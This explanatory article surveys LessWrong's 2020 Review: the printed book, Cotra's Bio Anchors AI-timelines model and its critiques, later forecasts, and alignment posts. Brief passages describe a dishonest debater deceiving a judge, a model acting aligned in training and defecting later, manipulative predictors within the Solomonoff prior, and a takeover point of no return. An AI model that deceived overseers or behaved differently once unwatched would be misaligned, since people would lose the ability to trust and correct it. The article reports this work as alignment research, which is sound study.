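The team hadn't decided whether to print a book when the prizes came out. It announced *The Carving of Reality* in August 2023, a year and a half after the vote. According to *Book Launch*, the set has 43 essays by 29 authors and cost $30. The number of essays happens to match Pace's estimate, though the editors didn't just print the top 43.

| Volume | Essays |
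|---|---|
| Coordination & Constraint | 16 |
| Alignment & Agency | 9 |
| Timelines & Takeoff | 7 |
| Reality & Reason | 11 |

Wentworth wrote six of the essays, more than anyone else. In the foreword to the first volume, the editors called microCOVID.org the highest-ranked post of 2020. It ranked first in the count of all voters and in the weighted counts, but not in the table that Raemon originally published.

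The most notable omission from the book is Cotra's report, the favourite of both established users and Alignment Forum users. Cotra's post was only about a page long and linked to a much longer document, which probably made it hard to print. Raemon had planned to include Yudkowsky's response to the report and a reply to Yudkowsky by Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, but neither is in the book. It instead includes Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on the report, "Biological Anchors: The Trick that Might or Might Not Work".

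The book also omits "The ground of optimization" and "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth". The editors also seem to have passed over the voters' favorite post by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology. In *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the posts under review, Vaniver named "Industrial literacy" as the best liked of Crawford's eight posts, but the book has "Why haven't we celebrated any major achievements lately?" instead. Vaniver was writing before the final vote, so the order may have changed.

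Posts that missed the book could still go into the online collection, which has room for about 50 posts from each year. Both "The ground of optimization" and "When Money Is Abundant" are in it. LessWrong's page for the collection offers printed sets only for posts from 2018, 2019 and 2020.

In February 2024, kave explained in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* why the team had turned away from print. Only a small fraction of the essays' readers saw the books, which took a very long time to make and needed constant work on shipping, sales and reprints. The team had already given up on arranging its own overseas sales of *The Carving of Reality* because the logistics were too much work.

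The new online version sorted the top 50 posts from every round into six "books" by subject and displayed reviews at the top of each post. Logged-in readers saw each essay darkened until they had read it. The team also added prediction markets, where people could bet on whether a recent post with more than 100 karma would reach the top 50 in its year's review.

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* did not make it into the book but has kept attracting attention. Its page lists later posts that link to it, including one from February 2025 on how fast AI might take off and another from May 2026 on AI sceptics.

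## What the winning posts said about AI timelines and alignment

AI was the largest subject on the 2020 ballot. In *2020 Review Article*, Vaniver sorted the posts with enough votes into seven subjects and put more than 40 under alignment, roughly twice as many as under any other. Vaniver said people interested in alignment might have voted more, but also remembered it as the year's largest subject. Among the winners, five of the ten leading posts in the previous section's table are about AI or the theory behind it. In LessWrong's online collection, 14 of the roughly 50 posts from 2020 are under AI, not counting Cotra's report.

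### How Cotra's forecast worked

Ajeya Cotra's "Draft report on AI timelines" is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is usually called "Bio Anchors" because it uses comparisons with living things to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI.

Scott Alexander explained the method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. It measures computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many a transformative AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses and took a weighted average. The most natural guesses started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest guess was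 all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution.

Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. This depended on how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Together these give the growth in "effective" computation. If a transformative AI needs R, the largest affordable training run today is C, and effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

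log(R/C) / log(g)

Because Cotra gave R a wide range of possible values, the model produces a probability for each year and not a single date. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the main figures from the report:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
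| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Alexander gives the median as 2053, but the difference is trivial given how wide the range is. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. The report came with a Python model, and readers could look up other people's forecasts for its inputs. In August 2022, Cotra changed the median to 2040.

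### Kokotajlo's review and Yudkowsky's objection

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed Cotra's report for the 2020 Review and called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model because Cotra had modelled what drives the trend, while other forecasters extended a trend line, listed factors that might help or hinder progress, or polled people with vaguely relevant credentials.

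Kokotajlo therefore objected to averaging Cotra's date with dates from other methods, such as extrapolating the growth of the world economy. He thought people should start from Cotra's model and change the inputs they disagree with. Someone who thinks the bottleneck is data, for example, can raise the amount of computation needed in 2020 and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. This makes the model very flexible, but it also means that a wrong date would almost never show that the framework is wrong, because the forecast depends mostly on the inputs.

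Kokotajlo disagreed with some of those inputs, thinking that the amount of computation needed in 2020 was probably lower than Cotra's estimate and worrying that it would fall faster than the report's rate of about a factor of ten per decade. Kokotajlo also wanted to forecast a different event, the point after which people could no longer prevent an AI takeover. In another post on the ballot, "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds", Kokotajlo argued that this point would probably come before AI had sped up economic growth.

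Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method itself in December 2021, while the Review was under way. He didn't trust the biological comparisons, and expected researchers to find new approaches that wouldn't show up as steady improvement in the old ones. Alexander illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Both arguments imply an earlier date than Cotra's.

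Holden Karnofsky replied later that month that the framework was more useful for setting rough limits on the date than for pinpointing it. That is a reasonable use, but the median mattered too. In the later discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 was a median of roughly 30 years. The commenter recalled that only Cotra's report gave that figure, while another of the organisation's reports gave a much later date and a third gave a much earlier one. They didn't think the organisation had set out to promote the view.

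### The input that was wrong

Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices turned out fairly close. Alexander's source for this is a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against data from the research group Epoch AI. Tom Davidson published that version in 2023. It added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that both versions had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. In both, training became about 30% more efficient each year, but its actual efficiency had roughly tripled each year.

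Cotra had warned that this input had the least research behind it. The main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of the 2012 model, AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the amount needed halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it might need several separate advances and because nobody could yet work on it directly, the way large groups of researchers can work on a narrow task with a clear score.

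A gain of 30% a year means the computation needed halves about every 32 months, twice as long as in the paper. This adjustment explains only part of the error. As a rough illustration, suppose effective computation has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the distance Alexander mentions, at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original forecasts | 3.6 times | 22 |
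| The same, with the paper's 16-month halving time | 4.7 times | 18 |
| The same, with efficiency tripling each year | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures for everything | 10.7 times | 12 |

Using the paper's rate unchanged would have saved about four years, and the true rate would have saved nine. The choice of task was a larger problem, because later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on how hard the task is, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, lists estimated halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months for language models, close to Crox's figure.

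Kokotajlo's review looks good in hindsight. He had worried that a factor of ten per decade, or about 26% a year, was too slow, and that rate turned out to be the most wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the date came out as 2030.

The model was also too confident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges, which might have shown how much the result depended on the value for algorithmic progress. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median forecast made in early 2026.

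### Was the method sound?

Alexander thinks Cotra got nearly everything right except one number. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, posted on LessWrong three days later, disputes this, arguing that if one guess in a chain has no connection with reality, the final answer has none either. A chain of rough guesses can work well if each is off by only a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an answer that is wrong by a factor of four or five.

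The post's main example is the evolution estimate, over 90% of which comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander was impressed by the calculation but argued that it hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out. Keeping only the estimate based on the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changed the result. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast for next year includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. Even if these cancelled out, nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

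I̶t is hard to settle this from one outcome, and Alexander admits that the average may have landed in a sensible place by luck.

Kokotajlo's later work suggests a middle position. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, still estimates how much effective computation a milestone requires, but it no longer bases the estimate on biology. It now uses what existing AI can do, including how much that AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

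The two essays also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach ever arrived. Around 2024, developers found that models did better when they used more computation on each answer. Alexander thinks this changed the pace too little to count. According to the reply, it is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let AI improve quickly without the usual hundredfold increase in training between generations. A commenter objected that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds whoever is right, since it only required one of the two routes to be fast. His forecast was also less demanding than Cotra's, which gave a probability for each year.

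### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Cotra has continued to find AI moving faster than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a seven-week-old forecast of AI models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The measure comes from METR, an AI testing organisation where Cotra now works. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best models would reach 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In February, one reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

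In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly improving at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. Cotra had already warned in March that METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure time horizons through the end of the year.

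The evidence that has changed forecasts most is about AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

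Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, a co-author, had expected this soonest of the group, with a 50% chance before 2029. Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

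A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from transformative AI, and neither has arrived yet. But if these forecasts are roughly right, the predicted date in the report that established users ranked first was about two decades too late.

### Hubinger's eleven proposals

Evan Hubinger's "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" compares plans that researchers had mostly described separately, and evaluates each on the same four criteria. One plan is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner.

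A training method is *outer aligned* if people would be happy with an AI that pursued exactly the goal the training rewards. Debate rewards winning, so it is outer aligned only if honesty is the best way to win. Beth Barnes, whose work on debate was also on the ballot, described a serious difficulty, which is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

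*Inner alignment* is the question of whether the AI really adopts that goal. A model might argue honestly throughout training for some other reason, and stop once circumstances change. Watching more debates wouldn't necessarily reveal this, so Hubinger's version of the proposal adds tools for inspecting the model's internals.

*Training competitiveness* concerns how much more a safe system costs to build than an unsafe one. If the difference is large, some developers will build the unsafe one. Debate can start with an ordinary language model, but the additional training has to work and human judgements take time.

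*Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system is as useful as its rivals. Debate produces a system that answers questions, and some buyers will want one that acts on its own. The question-answering system's answers are also only as reliable as the judge's ability to tell which side won.

The questions are useful because a plan can do well on one and badly on another. In a review that appears in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews 2020*, Kokotajlo called the post the best overview of the field so far. Kokotajlo had used it to introduce people to alignment strategies and often went back to it, though it didn't cover every strategy. Raemon guessed that this review had helped the post rank so highly. Researchers still study debate and tools for inspecting models, but nobody has shown that any of the eleven plans would work for AI much more capable than people.

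### Three more theoretical winners

Mark Xu's "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" explains Paul Christiano's argument that a method of prediction called the Solomonoff prior could go badly wrong. The method uses every program that could have produced the data so far and weights shorter ones more heavily, at 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. Some short programs, if they ran for long enough, would simulate whole universes with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere was using the method to make decisions, and produce predictions designed to influence those decisions.

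John Wentworth praised the post as a summary but thought its argument overlooked major objections. One is that enough data should rule out the manipulation. If a program of k bits produces the data, it starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and the method's total error in bits can exceed that program's by at most k. Manipulators who keep making false predictions therefore lose their influence. The objection is strong against constant manipulation but weaker against manipulators who predict accurately until one extremely important decision, because the limit is on the amount of error, not the harm it does.

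Vanessa Kosoy also thought the post was a good summary, but had nearly the opposite complaint. Xu seemed to attribute the problem partly to the method being a distorted model of reasoning, but Kosoy thought the danger was more general and could affect other powerful AI systems.

Kosoy also had reservations about Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization". Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders putting up a house are one example, since they will still finish it if a storm knocks down a wall. Kosoy found this a useful perspective on a word that people in AI safety often use loosely, but was less convinced by what Flint said about its relevance and applications. The definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl,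 so a researcher would need further criteria to identify the systems worth worrying about.

In "Alignment By Default", Wentworth argues that human values are a "natural abstraction", a pattern that many different learning systems would discover when trying to predict what people do. Wentworth saw only about a 10% chance of alignment coming about this way without special effort. One reviewer thought the words "by default" were the least important part, and found the idea more interesting as something researchers could try to bring about on purpose.

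Other alignment posts in the online collection include Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", Wentworth's "The Pointers Problem", Rafael Harth's "Inner Alignment: Explain like I'm 12 Edition", Andrew Critch's survey of research areas and Christiano's "Inaccessible information". A reviewer considered Christiano's post historically important because it looked like a step towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a research programme on getting AI systems to report what they know. The programme had a good deal of support by the time of the Review.
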